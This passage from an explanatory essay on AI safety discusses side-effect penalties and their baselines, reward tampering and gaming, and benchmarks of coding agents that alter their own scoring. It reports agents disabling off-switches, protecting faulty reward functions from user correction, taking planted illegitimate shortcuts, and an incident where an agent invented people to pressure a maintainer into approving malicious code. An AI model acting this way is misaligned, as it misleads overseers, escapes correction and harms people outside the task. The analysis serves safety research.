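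Both penalties also need a weight. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals and incurred a penalty of λ. Its net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 it never finished. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that led to the best behaviour, as measured by a score that the agent couldn't see. A designer who had such a score for a real building would have little need for the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running, with a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but a person or a system still has to recognise those outcomes.

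### What would have happened otherwise

The choice of baseline can do more damage than the choice of measure. The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a goal elsewhere, and the dish isn't in its way. But once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. Agents with penalties based on either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt to prevent this, which kept the customer from eating it, while agents with no penalty usually left it alone.

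A second baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the agent has no reason to interfere with the customer, who would have eaten anyway. In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. Agents with discounted relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

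The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs the penalty for lifting the vase once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in five small grids. The possible harms were cornering a box, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, undoing a rescue and blocking a delivery to somebody else. The table shows which versions of their penalty avoided each harm:

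| Version | Box | Person | Off-switch | Rescue | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. An agent that disables its off-switch one step before it has to is hardly better off than one that waits, because the one that waits can still disable the switch on the next step. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch early is 1, even though staying on forever is worth 250 points at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. They correct this by imagining the agent doing nothing for several steps after each choice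 and comparing the results.

The door example shows an advantage of the second baseline that the vase test does not. Under that baseline, the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the door stays open, so it has a reason to get the door shut after the trip, as the colleague in B would want. Under stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized only when it opens the door. Getting the door shut afterward earns it nothing, and may bring a second penalty if gains and losses both count. Undoing one's own work is bad when the work was the purpose of the task, as with the vase, but often good when it was only a means, as with the door. None of the three baselines distinguishes these cases.

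Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a deviation. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they note that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from Kosoy, in which the standard is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy uses it to judge how well an agent performs, not to penalise its effects, but it would avoid the crash in the driving example because a human driver would stay on the road.

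*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) presents a method that rewards the agent for staying able to do tasks it may be given later. The method uses a baseline policy to represent what happens by default, so that the agent doesn't try to prevent outcomes it didn't cause. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere when the result of each action is certain, but it takes the baseline policy as given. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed penalties for side effects and concluded that important challenges remained.

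Relative reachability is also hard to compute because it compares every pair of states. The building with 100 cells and ten doors has 102,400 states once the model includes the doors, and so about ten billion pairs. Attainable utility needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal, so Turner and colleagues expect it to scale better.

### Whose options the penalties protect

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a deeper criticism, which is that attainable utility and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options, and these are not the same as other people's welfare. In the door example, the robot receives a relative reachability penalty of 0.5 for removing a door that nobody needs, but no penalty for leaving the door open all day while the colleague tries to record, because it could still have the door shut.

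Adding "quiet in B" to the auxiliary goals would not solve this, because the penalty would then depend on how well the robot could make B quiet if it tried. A robot that can get the door shut in one step keeps nearly all of that ability, however noisy B is now.

The alternative is to measure the harm itself and decide how it ranks against the task. According to the same paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues learn a penalty from feedback but put the assigned task first, reducing side effects only as far as a fixed allowance of lost performance permits. With an allowance of 1 point per trip, the robot would keep using the door however much this harmed the colleague, because going round loses 1.71 points. The paper itself reverses this order, requiring the agent to first keep harm to others at an acceptable level and then pursue its own objective within that limit. The robot would then go round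 whenever the noise was unacceptable, even if the detour were very long.

Penalising an agent for harming others can also make it less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that grant one another favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm in those cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Telling the agents about errors their earlier actions had caused seemed to help them keep granting favours, but in safer ways. In the office example, that would mean telling the robot about the interviews, so that it could ask the user to shut the door behind it instead of always going round.

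How much an agent will give up to avoid a harm may also depend on the victim. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will give up resources to avoid killing animals. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

An agent can also harm people by trying to enlist them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an AI agent working on a cybersecurity test had invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The maintainer refused, but still had to resist the agent despite never having agreed to take part in the test.

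### When only the measurement improves

Suppose the robot recognises B by an electronic tag on the wall. Its reward program gives 0 points for staying beside the tag and −1 for anything else. Somebody could open the door for the robot, or could carry the tag to A. Either change costs 0.5 points. If the tag is at A, the robot's best policy is to stay where it is:

| Change | J − C by the robot's reward | J − C by what the user wants |
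|---|---|---|
| None | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Open the door | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Move the tag to A | −0.50 | −10.50 |

Moving the tag is the best change as measured by the robot's own reward, but the robot never reaches B and the user never gets the package.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its user intended. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the observed reward. An agent can tamper either with the reward function, for instance by rewriting the program to give 0 points everywhere, or with the function's input, so that an unaltered program works from false information, as with the tag.

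The main example is a grid where the user wants diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area. The reward program at first mistakenly rewards rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent passes them. In certain cells, the agent can also change the rewards itself. An ordinary learning agent gets the most reward by setting the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collecting everything. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, because the designers assumed the user would correct the program. In a second version, the agent can in effect stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera.

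Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP can't show whether tampering has occurred. Carrying a tag and opening a door are both just changes in what follows from an action. To tell them apart, the modeller has to say which part of the world does the measuring and what the user wants from the rest. Let V* be the value of a policy by the intended reward, and let π_θ be the policy the agent would actually adopt in configuration θ. The user's goal is better served, after costs, when

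$$V^*(\theta,\pi_\theta)-C(\theta)>V^*(\theta_0,\pi_0)$$

Opening the door passes the test, and moving the tag fails it by nearly eight points. Even if the owner can't calculate V*, they can ask the user whether the package arrived.

Changing the measuring equipment is not always tampering. If the tag had fallen off the wall at B, every policy would score −10, so the robot would have no reason to go anywhere. Putting the tag back would raise the observed reward and also get the package delivered.

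Some empty gains involve no tampering. If the owner rewarded the robot each time it got a door opened, it could have the same door opened and shut all day. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming, because the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the process that produces it. The comparison of V* detects both tampering and gaming.

They also examine designs that remove the reason to tamper. In one, the agent judges future events by its present reward function. A robot considering a program that gives 0 points everywhere would still score sitting at A forever as −10, because it would use its present program. But if such an agent plans for its own later choices, it may also protect a faulty reward function from correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. A variant that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user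 or alter the rewards, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

To handle false inputs, the reward can depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors report. If a robot knows somebody has moved the tag, it still believes it is at A and loses a point per step. This works only if the reward program interprets the robot's beliefs correctly. Neither design helps the colleague in B, because an untampered reward can still leave out the interviews.

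Agents that write software can often reach the tests that score them. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies agents that build machine-learning models and receive a single score for the result. An agent can raise the score by improving the model, changing how the score is calculated or reported, or using test data it should not have seen. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents took illegitimate shortcuts that the researchers had planted in three such tasks. Seven agents took them in an average of 57 per cent of runs, with individual agents ranging from 21 to 76 per cent. These figures cover every kind of illegitimate gain, not only altered scoring, and two language models judged which gains were illegitimate. Because the shortcuts were planted, the rates may not apply to ordinary work.

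One defence is to put the scoring out of the agent's reach. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks on the scoring and on the test data. They found that a single defence blocked only one kind of attack, while a combination blocked both. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this isolation to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they prefer designs that give an agent nothing to gain from tampering.
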